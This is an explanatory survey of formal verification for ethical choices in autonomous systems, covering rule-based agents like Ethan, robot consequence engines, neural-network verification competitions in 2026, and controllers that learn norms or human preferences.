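The agent compares the worst concern on each route. This is 2 on the left, 3 on the right and 4 straight ahead, so it turns left and probably breaks some lights. Going straight would violate one concern instead of two, but the number of violations matters only when routes are equally bad at the higher ranks.

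Such a tie occurs in another scenario, where the aircraft is low on fuel. Landing on an empty public road and landing in a field with power lines both risk damage to critical infrastructure (rank 4). Landing in the field also risks a collision with objects on the ground (rank 3), so the agent picks the road. Like Drechsler and Plump's program, the agent considers only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how badly.

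### A proof over 54 states

Dennis and colleagues ran their formal check on a different scenario from the brake failure. An unmanned aircraft is cruising when another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps approaching. The planner offers three more plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule. An emergency landing breaks the rule on staying above 500 feet and risks hitting objects on the ground and another aircraft. Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft. The model allowed the intruder to appear or disappear at any moment and each plan to succeed or fail, so the checker covered every order in which the agent might try the plans.

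The researchers verified four properties, one for each concern. The property for collisions with objects on the ground (φ₃) also mentions collisions with aircraft (φ₄), which are worse:

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

B means the agent believes the statement that follows. In plain English, whenever the agent's chosen plan might hit something on the ground, every plan it has not yet tried might also hit something on the ground or might hit an aircraft. Each property took 21 to 25 seconds to verify on a desktop computer, and the checker explored 54 states.

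These four properties do not determine the agent's choice. Suppose turning left has failed, leaving the emergency landing and the return to base. Both risk hitting an aircraft, and the landing violates two further concerns, so Ethan returns to base. But an agent that chose the landing would also satisfy all four properties, because returning to base risks hitting an aircraft, which is the worst concern and is on every list. Dennis and colleagues note that similar properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. Their longer article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), reports a proof that it does so "to the best of its beliefs".

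The 2013 paper calls the work preliminary and leaves open how well it scales. The researchers also had to give the agent beliefs that only the checker needed. They considered this undesirable because such additions can affect how the program runs.

### Predicting who will fall into the hole

In Ethan, the planner supplies the ethical labels. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol designed a robot that works out the consequences itself, using a "consequence engine" that simulates each possible action and predicts what would happen to the robot and any people nearby. In the group's example, a person is walking towards a hole. An outcome scores 0 if someone is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. If the robot keeps out of the way, the person falls and scores 10, but if it blocks the path, the two collide and both score 4. The engine compares people's scores before the robot's, so the robot blocks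 the path.

The group tested this on small wheeled robots, with other robots playing the people. With one "person" in danger, the robot saved it every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine in a form that Agent Java PathFinder could check. They replaced the physical arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved that a person never fell in if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to reach them.

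The researchers could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because it was sometimes between the robot and the person. A further calculation showed that one of the two people never fell in and the other fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, and by the time it could tell that anyone was in danger, the hole was in the way.

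Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine on its own, without any grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes (a person falls, the robot falls, a person collides, the robot collides). Each action therefore had 16 possible results, and the four together had 65,536. The checker proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. This proof holds in any surroundings, including the grid where one person falls 72% of the time. The engine chooses the best available action, but it predicts only one action ahead, so it can choose a harmless action that leaves it with only bad options later.

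### Asimov's laws and 1.7 million states

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) connected a proof of this type to working robots. Each robot has a separate ethical layer with four parts. One simulates the tasks the controller suggests. Another adds new tasks if all the suggestions would let a person come to harm. A decision module picks the best task, and a recorder logs the reasoning for later inspection.

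The decision module follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting people first, obeying them second and protecting the robot third. Bremner and colleagues used the laws as a simple test case and do not recommend them for real robots.

In one trial, a second robot played a person walking towards a dangerous object. The ethical robot compared five tasks: going to the dangerous object, going to a safe one, or intercepting the "person" at one of three points. Only two of the interception points kept the "person" far enough from danger, and the ethical robot chose the one that was safer for itself. It misjudged the travel times and arrived from the side, but the "person" still stopped. In another trial, the "person" had ordered the ethical robot to go to the dangerous object. The ethical robot rescued the "person" first and then obeyed.

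Bremner and colleagues verified the decision module alone, replacing the simulations with every possible result of comparing two tasks. For example, task 1 might be safer for the person than task 2, less safe, or equally safe. They verified one property for each law. For the third law, they verified that if the robot picks the task more dangerous for itself, then the other task was worse for the person or took the robot further from where it had been told to go.

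| Tasks to choose from | States in the model | Time to verify each property |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

A third task made the model over 1,400 times larger. Even these figures required extra assumptions, because Bremner and colleagues had to stop their first attempt with three tasks after a week. That attempt allowed circular comparisons, in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1. The module selects nothing in such a case, so the checker quickly found a counterexample to the claim that the robot always picks a task. They then excluded circular comparisons, arguing informally that real distances never produce them. They also suggest using a runtime monitor to detect when such assumptions fail in service.

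Three tasks were considered sufficient for the check because the ethical layer adds three of its own. But the controller's two original tasks stay in the comparison, so the robot in the rescue trial had five to choose from, a case the checker did not cover.

Theorem proving may avoid this growth, because it derives a property by logical steps instead of visiting every state. In *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) propose turning ranked moral rules into a single condition that must always hold, which a theorem prover can then try to prove. In their example, an agent must tell two others why a meeting date does not suit it. It should tell the truth, but not hurting anyone ranks higher. If the truth would hurt only one of them, the condition requires the agent to give that one a harmless answer and tell the other the truth. They worked this out for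 two moral rules. No prover can settle every statement in the logic they use, so some proofs may need human help.

Boissier and colleagues also criticised the 2015 consequence engine for having only one ethical rule, which was to choose whatever is safest for people. This objection applies less to Ethan, which has several ranked concerns, and to Bremner's robot, which has three laws.

### What the proofs assume

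All these proofs take the descriptions of the options as given. In the brake-failure case, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand, and one label appears incomplete, because there are runway lights on both sides but only the left turn is labelled as hitting airport hardware. This makes no difference as long as the planner's data include the worker on the right, since hitting a person is ranked as worse than hitting a light. But if a camera missed the worker, the right turn would be labelled only with damage to the aircraft, the mildest harm. The agent would turn right and hit the worker, and it would still have chosen the most ethical plan according to its beliefs.

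Dennis and Fisher found the same weakness in the case studies they surveyed, which either used very simple methods to turn sensor data into ethical labels or relied on an oracle, meaning that the researchers supplied the correct labels. In Bremner's trials, four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects, and the researchers told the robot which object was dangerous. A driverless train would have to detect people and animals near its track without such markers.

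The proofs also assume that the list of options is complete. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023), which applies model checking to teams of people and drones, describes a drone about to run out of battery above a packed football stadium. It can crash into the stadium, or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. A model checker could prove that the drone picks the option its policy ranks as less bad. That proof would still hold if the planner had failed to list an empty car park within reach. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the options their planner generates are unlikely to be the best available.

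Finally, Ethan's ethical reasoning starts only after the agent detects that its ordinary plans are not working. An aircraft that did not detect its brake failure would continue on its normal route without using the ranking.

### The claims that remain open

These results establish the first of the four claims that a full proof would need, that the decision follows the stated policy. The proofs cover only small models, but they address explicit ethical choices between bad options, not only collision avoidance.

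These proofs do not show that the policy is right. Bremner and colleagues proved that a robot obeys a code that they regard as unsuitable. In a smaller example, the program printed in the 2013 aircraft paper lists the brake-failure ranks in reverse, with 1 for hitting the crewed aircraft and 4 for damaging the unmanned one. This is presumably a slip, since the text and the other scenarios use the opposite order. Under the paper's rule that lower ranks are less serious, an agent with the printed list would drive straight into the crewed aircraft. A checker that took its requirement from the same list would confirm that the agent was following its policy. A checker would find the error only if someone had written the requirement separately, with the concerns in the intended order. Checks of specific scenarios, like those Dennis and Fisher recommend after the smart home that would not evacuate,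 can reveal such mistakes. In their emergency-landing example, such a check confirmed that an aircraft never lands on a public road when an empty field is available.

By design, the proofs do not cover the third claim, that the facts are true. The checker feeds the agent every possible combination of inputs so that nobody has to model where the inputs come from. The result covers the agent's response to both true and false reports, but it does not establish which reports are false.

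The fourth claim, that everything still holds after further learning, does not apply to a program that never learns. Its developers can still edit its plans or policy, but they know what they changed and can run the checker again. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a reasoner that updates its own rules when its context changes. The paper uses model checking to verify that the reasoner respects the key values of the people affected in every context. This works because the developers write down the contexts and the rule changes in advance.

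## What can be proved about a neural network once training has stopped?

Once a neural network's training has stopped, researchers can prove that it gives an acceptable output for every input in a precisely described set. The model checkers that worked on hand-written agents are of little use here, because a network has no beliefs or plans to step through. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers fixed during training (the network's parameters), adds up the results and applies a simple function. The most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

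The specification names a set of inputs, X, and a set of allowed outputs, Y. If f is the function that the network computes, the statement to prove is:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

For a network that controls a train's brakes, X might contain every case in which the speed is between 80 and 100 km/h and an obstacle is less than 500 metres ahead, and Y might contain only the command for full braking.

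### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how the methods work. Both inputs, x1 and x2, lie between 0 and 1.

output = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The property to prove is that the output is never more than 1.5.

The quickest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number with a range and carries the ranges through the network. Since each input lies between 0 and 1, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both lie between −1 and 1. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1. The method therefore bounds the sum between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method has not proved the property.

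The property is still true. Reaching 2 would require x1 to exceed x2 by 1 while x2 exceeded x1 by 1, which is impossible. The method missed this because it treated the two neurons as independent. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) call this the dependency problem in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. It arises whenever a variable appears more than once in a calculation.

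Splitting the problem into cases solves it. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second neuron gives 0 and the first gives at most 1. If x2 is larger, the first gives 0 and the second gives at most 1. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

Splitting can produce exponentially many cases. Every neuron whose input might be positive or negative doubles the number, so 300 such neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. In practice, many neurons keep the same sign throughout X, and a tool splits a case only when its bounds are too loose. But the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

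Better bounds reduce the need to split. Linear bound propagation keeps track of straight-line limits instead of plain ranges. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applied to both neurons, this gives:

output ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, and the proof needs no cases at all.

If the property had been "at most 0.9", no method could have proved it, and a tool should instead report a counterexample, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Many tools look for counterexamples first because finding one often takes little computation. But *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search that finds none does not guarantee that the property holds.

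### ACAS Xu: from one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Much of this research has used networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system, ACAS Xu, either reports "clear of conflict" or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up its advice in tables of over 2 gigabytes, which were too large for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Engineers proposed replacing the tables with networks that take up about 3 megabytes. The 45 networks have 300 ReLU neurons each.

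Early proofs concerned the networks alone. In one experiment, researchers looked for regions of inputs in which a network always gives the same advice. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions. For 125 of them, the proofs show that the network always gives the same advice. For the other 52, they rule out only particular wrong advice.

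People still have to decide what counts as an error. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes six regions in which a verification tool found inputs that received different advice from the rest of the region. Experts on ACAS Xu dismissed these inputs as border cases of little importance. The tool had correctly shown that the advice was not the same throughout each region, but the experts did not think that uniform advice was the right property to require.

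These proofs also cover only one piece of advice, whereas a collision results from a series of them. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that a safety guarantee therefore has to include how the aircraft moves. This is called closed-loop verification because the network's advice changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next inputs.

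Closed-loop verification later showed that networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu were unsafe. In an example from *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), two aircraft are flying at the same altitude, and the one with the system has already cleared the other's path. The system at first correctly reports "clear of conflict", but then advises a weak right turn when the other aircraft is about 54,500 feet (17 km) away. The turns that follow take the aircraft back into the other's path and cause a near mid-air collision that would not have happened without the system.

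This result applies to the prototype and may not apply to every later version. But it shows that even correct proofs about single pieces of advice do not together prove that the aircraft avoids collisions.

### The 2026 competition for single networks

Researchers compare verification tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' report, covers 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the main track. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting. It settled 3,164 questions (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

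The ACAS Xu questions are now routine. The first attempts at them took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winner's results on some of the other questions were less complete:

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
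| Steers a taxiing aircraft by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Generates images of a car ahead and estimates its distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifies small photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifies small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The winner answered 94% of the questions overall, but that figure depends on which questions were chosen and does not estimate how many real networks the tools could verify. Almost a third of the questions came from one benchmark, about sentence classifiers with only 4,000 parameters, and the winner answered all of them. Without that benchmark, its share falls to 91%. On the other hand, the people who set the photograph questions had removed the easy ones.

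Verification can also show that a network violates the required property, as with the 47 violations in ACAS Xu. Networks that are easier to verify tend to be worse at their task. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed image classifiers trained to be as easy to verify as possible. One of them classified 83.5% of test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a tool could prove that the answer stayed correct if no brightness value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. With a permitted change of 8 steps, a similar network classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

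The tools make mistakes. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool had 955 such answers, largely because of a late bug. The winner had one, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Two researchers had created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SobolBox, which samples a network's outputs and can declare a property true without a strict proof, gave two wrong answers about the generated images of cars. A project that relied on one of these tools would have to trust the tool as well as the network. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

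### Networks that control a moving vehicle

To verify a network in a closed loop, a tool starts with a range of possible states, such as every position and speed within certain limits. It bounds the network's commands for all these states, then bounds where the vehicle could be at the next command, and repeats. If none of the resulting ranges includes an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the period covered. Each overestimate carries into the next step, so the ranges may grow until they include a crash that could never happen, in which case the tool can't establish whether the vehicle is safe.

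A second annual competition tests this kind of verification. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems, which had 23 versions in all (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers (the layers between input and output). At least one tool proved the property in 14 versions, and at least one found a violation in another seven. The other two were unresolved, although for each of them one tool proved the property for a smaller range of starting states. The results were almost the same as in 2025, apart from some gains in speed.

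One problem concerns adaptive cruise control. Two cars are travelling at just over 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres apart, when the front car brakes. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the rear car, and the gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that the network meets this requirement in under four seconds of computing time. But the proof covers only five seconds of driving, after which the front car is still moving at over 20 metres per second, so it does not cover braking to a standstill. It also allows each car's starting speed to vary by only 0.2 metres per second.

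Another problem involves a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. An aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below it, and the vertical gap has to stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The advice leaves the pilot some choice about how sharply to respond. Two of the tools tried both a middling response and the worst permitted one, with these results:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middling response | Worst permitted response |
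|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with another, even though both follow the advice. A proof based on an intermediate pilot response would be correct, but its usefulness would depend on how pilots actually behave.

### Controllers trained together with a proof

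Instead of training a controller first and trying to verify it afterwards, engineers can train it together with a certificate, a mathematical function that makes the proof easier. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which works like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the height is above zero everywhere except at the bottom, and the marble is always losing height, it must end up at the bottom. For a vehicle, the bottom is the state the controller should return to, such as the centre of the lane. The function V has to meet two conditions in every other state:

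V > 0 and dV/dt < 0

The second condition means that V is falling. Each condition concerns a single moment, so a tool can check both without calculating the vehicle's future motion.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, train one network as the controller and another as V. A solver then looks for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If it finds one, they add it to the training data and train again. When it finds none, the conditions hold throughout the region it searched. The solver is not precise enough very close to the target state, so they use a separate calculation there.

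The guarantee depends on an estimate of the vehicle's equations of motion, made from recorded data on the assumption that these equations combine functions from a known list. The method can allow for limited errors in the data, but if the list leaves out something important, such as the effect of a side wind, the proof does not apply to the real vehicle.

Harapanahalli and colleagues use a certificate to show that different paths converge. If a gust pushes a drone off its planned path, the distance to that path, measured in a suitable way, shrinks at a guaranteed rate. They trained a controller and a certificate in under ten minutes for a simulated four-rotor drone whose state is described by ten numbers. The guarantee applies only while the drone stays within the verified region, which the certificate alone does not ensure.

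Their work also shows that the way a formula is written can determine whether a proof succeeds. In a small example, they needed to show that a quantity is never positive. One version of the formula gave a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which left positive values possible. An equivalent version with fewer repeated variables gave a range from −5 to 0, which completed the proof. Better mathematics also reduced the number of checks for the quadrotor from over 10³⁰ to 1,024.

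These certificates concern stability, so a car could follow its path perfectly and still hit someone standing on it. Safety certificates come closer to what ethics requires. They define a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves once inside. The 2026 competition for single networks included 12 proposed certificates of this type, for control tasks with up to six state variables. The best tools proved six valid and found counterexamples to the other six.

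### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, blocking the last unsafe action may not help. Several seconds before a car hits an obstacle, it may already be going too fast to stop in time, so the mistake came even earlier. Retraining the network might correct the mistake, but it changes behaviour everywhere and can introduce new failures.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a failed proof to find a local repair. Their method, ReachECO, follows all the states the vehicle could reach until some of them lead to danger. It then looks for a different action at that point that keeps the vehicle safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a sequence of actions one step longer. Once it has found safe alternatives for every failure, it checks that they are compatible, changes the controller and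 resumes verification from the earliest step the change could affect.

The method needs a controller that divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and assigns one action to each. Training sets the actions, but engineers can then change the action in one cell without changing the others. Kresse and colleagues proved that the repair process always ends, and that any controller it certifies is safe within the model. They repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a simple car.

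ReachECO may also change a controller that was already safe, because the ranges it computes can include states the vehicle would never reach. It repairs only the unsafe behavior the specification describes. If the unsafe states include hitting a wall but not frightening a cyclist by passing too close, the repaired car may avoid the wall by passing closer to the cyclist.

### How large are the networks that drive cars?

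Networks that drive cars are far larger than those researchers have verified. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, a driving model released for research in January 2026, has about 10 billion, over 70 times as many. The gap is much wider for closed-loop proofs. The network in the cruise control problem has fewer than 2,000 parameters, so Alpamayo 1 is more than five million times larger.

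The difficulty of verification also depends on the type of network. Many recent driving models are transformers, the design behind large language models. Their calculations are harder to bound than those of plain ReLU networks. One benchmark in the competition consists entirely of transformers that classify images. The α,β-CROWN team reduced them to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters to make verification feasible. These small transformers classify only about 60% of test photographs correctly.

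The difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary. The winning tool settled 20 of the 21 questions about generated images of a car, even though the largest of those networks had 68 million parameters, because only five inputs could vary. The CIFAR-100 networks had fewer than 4 million parameters, but all 3,072 inputs could vary slightly, and the tool left 40 of the 200 questions open. A driving model has many parameters and takes in images from several cameras, so both its size and its number of inputs make it difficult to verify.

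### Images, vehicles and rounding

Even a tool that could handle a driving model would need a specification, and nobody knows how to write one for camera images. Proving that the car brakes for every image that contains a pedestrian would require defining the input set X as exactly those images. Anyone who could do that would already have a perfect pedestrian detector and would not need the network.

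Researchers therefore use substitutes, most commonly a proof that small changes to the pixels of a photograph that a person has labelled do not change the network's answer. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark uses only three photographs for each network, each with five limits on how much the pixels may change. One of these networks recognised 96% of German signs in ordinary tests but only 82% of Chinese ones, a gap that proofs about images close to three German photographs could not have revealed.

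Another benchmark covers camera movements, which are more realistic than arbitrary pixel changes. But its typical movements are a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much less than the vibration of a moving train.

A more ambitious substitute is to attach an image generator to the network. In the taxiing benchmark, the generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for changes in the surroundings, into a camera image. Because only four numbers vary, a tool can cover every position within certain limits. The proof applies to all the images the generator can produce, but only to those, so a proof about a pedestrian detector would not cover a person in a wheelchair if the generator had never learned to draw one.

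The model of the vehicle can be wrong as well. In one of the closed-loop problems, a network has to keep a pendulum within certain angles. Three tools proved that it does, assuming that the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool checked the same network but assumed continuous updates, and found a violation. Similarly, a proof that a train stops before an obstacle would assume a certain grip between wheel and rail, which wet leaves can reduce. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, list the modelling of an unpredictable environment among the main difficulties in verifying autonomous systems. In one of their case studies, on a robot arm for catching space debris, physical tests exposed problems with requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation.

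Finally, computers round numbers, while most proofs assume exact arithmetic. The same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware or software. The competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a tiny amount, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be correct under the rules. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

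Rounding is the easiest of these problems to handle. Engineers can leave a margin, as in the hand-worked example, where the limit was 1.5 and the output never exceeded 1. They can also use tools that account for rounding, or controllers like those of Kresse and colleagues, which work as exact logical circuits. A margin does not help when the images in the proof include no wheelchair user, because nobody can say how far those images are from the ones a train will encounter.

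### Which ethical properties can a network's specification express?

An ethical requirement can become a specification for a network if it is a condition on numbers that enter and leave the network. The classifier in the burning train, which might mistake a fire in a tunnel for normal operation, is a good candidate. Engineers could specify:

for every x with a fire alarm on and a position inside a tunnel, class(x) ≠ normal

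If the classifier takes a few sensor readings, it could be as small as an ACAS Xu network, and current tools could probably verify it. The proof would show that the classifier responds correctly to the alarm, but not that the alarm goes off when there is a fire. If the network had to recognise smoke in a camera image, engineers again could not define the set of inputs.

Some forms of non-discrimination can also be stated this way, such as Germany's planned ban on classifying people by age. For a network that receives a person's estimated age as a number, engineers could require that changing only this number never changes the decision. This requirement compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's specification language could not express until the version released in 2026. But a network that works directly from camera images has no separate input for age. Age affects thousands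 of pixels at once, and nobody can say exactly which pixels would change if the same person were 30 years older.

A third possible rule is that if the predicted deaths for one stopping place go up and nothing else changes, the network should not become more likely to stop there. Engineers call this monotonicity, and the 2026 competition included monotonicity questions about ACAS Xu. The rule is useful because people can agree on it without agreeing how many injuries are as bad as one death.

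One objection is that these properties are easiest to state where a network is least necessary. If the inputs are an alarm, a position and three casualty forecasts, a programmer can write the rule directly, and the methods for hand-written agents apply. The objection is strong for the choice between stopping places, which takes one line of code. It is weaker for systems like ACAS Xu, where engineers wanted networks because the written-out tables were too large, or for a classifier that has to combine dozens of noisy sensors. A network can be worth having in those cases, and its inputs are still numbers with a clear meaning.

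None of these tools can check requirements such as treating passengers with respect, or not exposing one group of road users to an unfair share of risk, until someone expresses them as numerical conditions. For the risk requirement, someone would have to choose how to measure risk, which groups to compare and the largest acceptable difference between them.

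## Can a component learn its ethics and still be verified?

Engineers can let a component learn what people consider right, much as an object detector learns what a pedestrian looks like, instead of writing ethical requirements as numerical conditions. But a proof still needs a specification, so what can be proved depends largely on which requirements remain in writing after training. Researchers have tried to make components learn values from human judgements, learn a task under written norms, or learn the norms themselves in a readable form.

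### Learning from two people's preferences

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a small neural network to take over from a self-driving car when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The network can hold course or swerve left or right. Its input is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The researchers prepared 200 scenarios, used 160 for training and kept 40 for testing.

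They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to earn a higher score, the reward. Most of the reward came from human judgements. Two people looked at pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, then learned to give each action a score R that fitted their choices:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

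If A and B have the same score, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point more, it predicts a rater will pick A about 73% of the time. Only the differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A high score therefore means only that the raters would probably prefer an action to one with a lower score, not that the action is acceptable.

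Mbrice and colleagues compared the trained network with a written rule to choose the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The network followed the rule in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). It never swerved left, although the rule required this in half of the full set of 200 scenarios. A program that always swerved left would have scored 50% on the full set.

The researchers then removed the human feedback and trained the network on a reward calculated directly from each scenario. Accuracy peaked at 90.3% during training. The 42.5% was a test result, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to show that a network of this kind could learn most of the rule, and that something about the human feedback had led it to learn something else.

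Mbrice and colleagues report that the network chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios. They think the raters rewarded heroism and disliked actively steering harm towards anyone. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The rule counts only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its own passengers to spare pedestrians would often be following it. The reward model may also have learned the raters' choices badly. During training, its scores levelled off while the true results kept getting worse. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model had picked up accidental features of a small set of judgements. They don't report how often the finished network agreed with the two raters, so readers cannot separate the raters' values from the effects of training.

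Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be generalized to people as a whole, because the study used only two raters. It does show that developers can state one policy, train a component on human feedback, and get a component that follows a different policy. The researchers could measure the difference only because they had also written the stated policy down as a rule.

The network has about 44,000 parameters, roughly three times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and is small enough that current tools could probably check it against the casualty rule. They would quickly find a counterexample, since any scenario in which only a left swerve minimises casualties is one. But if the raters' preferences are themselves the policy, nobody can prove that the network follows it in a new scenario, because the raters' judgements exist only for the pairs they saw. Asking many more people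 would give better evidence on whether the policy is right, but it would not provide a specification to check the network against.

### Norms kept separate from the reward

A second approach lets the component learn its task from a reward and keeps the ethical requirements separate, as written norms. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) give the example of a care robot that reminds someone to take medication, helps them shower and makes breakfast. The quickest order earns the most reward, but the person may expect breakfast after the shower, and medication after breakfast except on fasting days. Makarova and Abbas argue that it is very hard to design a single reward that balances speed with these expectations, so they express the norms in deontic logic.

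One of their test norms, for a robot moving around a grid, is:

P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal)

In plain English, the robot must have at least an 85% chance of reaching its goal without entering a hazard first. The method starts with a policy that satisfies the norm, where a policy is a table that gives one action for each state. It then goes through the states one at a time:

1. For each available action, it calculates the chance of satisfying the norm if the robot takes that action and then follows the current policy.
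2. It discards every action whose chance is below the limit.
3. It switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if that is better than the current one.

The method stops when a full round leaves the policy unchanged. Makarova and Abbas present a theorem that the final policy satisfies the norm and that no permitted change to the policy in a single state would increase the reward.

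The proof seems to have a gap. The norm applies to the whole journey from the starting state, but the method tests each state separately. Suppose the norm requires at least a 50% chance of success, and the robot's first move succeeds 90% of the time. At the next state, the robot can choose between certain success and a better-rewarded action that succeeds half the time. The method permits the riskier action because it meets the 50% minimum at that state. But the chance of success from the start is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, which breaks the norm.

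Engineers can address this by checking the finished policy instead of relying on the theorem. The policy is a finite table and the model gives the probability of every move, so a model checker can calculate the chance of success from the starting state. Makarova and Abbas checked the policies from their experiments. A successful check proves that the policy's decisions follow the stated norm, however it was learned, as long as the model is accurate.

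The method requires all these probabilities in advance, which makes it closer to planning than to learning from experience. The experiments used one model with four states and one with six. Even on these small models, the method sometimes stopped at a poor solution. In one test on the six-state model, it settled on a policy worth 26 points when the best permitted policy was worth nearly 79. Occasional random choices can help it move on from a poor solution, but the theorem does not cover them. With the 85% norm, the method found the top policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even at its best setting.

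Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, does not assume a known model. His simulated taxi learns by trial and error, and for each action it estimates both the future reward and the number of future violations. A separate program judges the violations by weighing arguments from the people concerned. The law forbids stopping on the road, for example. The taxi company argues that taxis are an exception, but a parking space nearby cancels the exception. A taxi that wants to pick up a customer in a city with a 50 km/h limit, close to a parking space, might have these estimates:

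| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest reward, so no reward can make up for a violation. It therefore drives on at 50 km/h.

Alcaraz tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with three norms: no driving on the pavement, no speeding and no stopping on the road. In tests after two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation, but Alcaraz states that the method comes with no formal guarantees. The taxi's estimates depend on its experience, so they may be wrong in situations it rarely met. A model checker could examine the finished policy in every state of this small grid, but a city has too many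 states for that.

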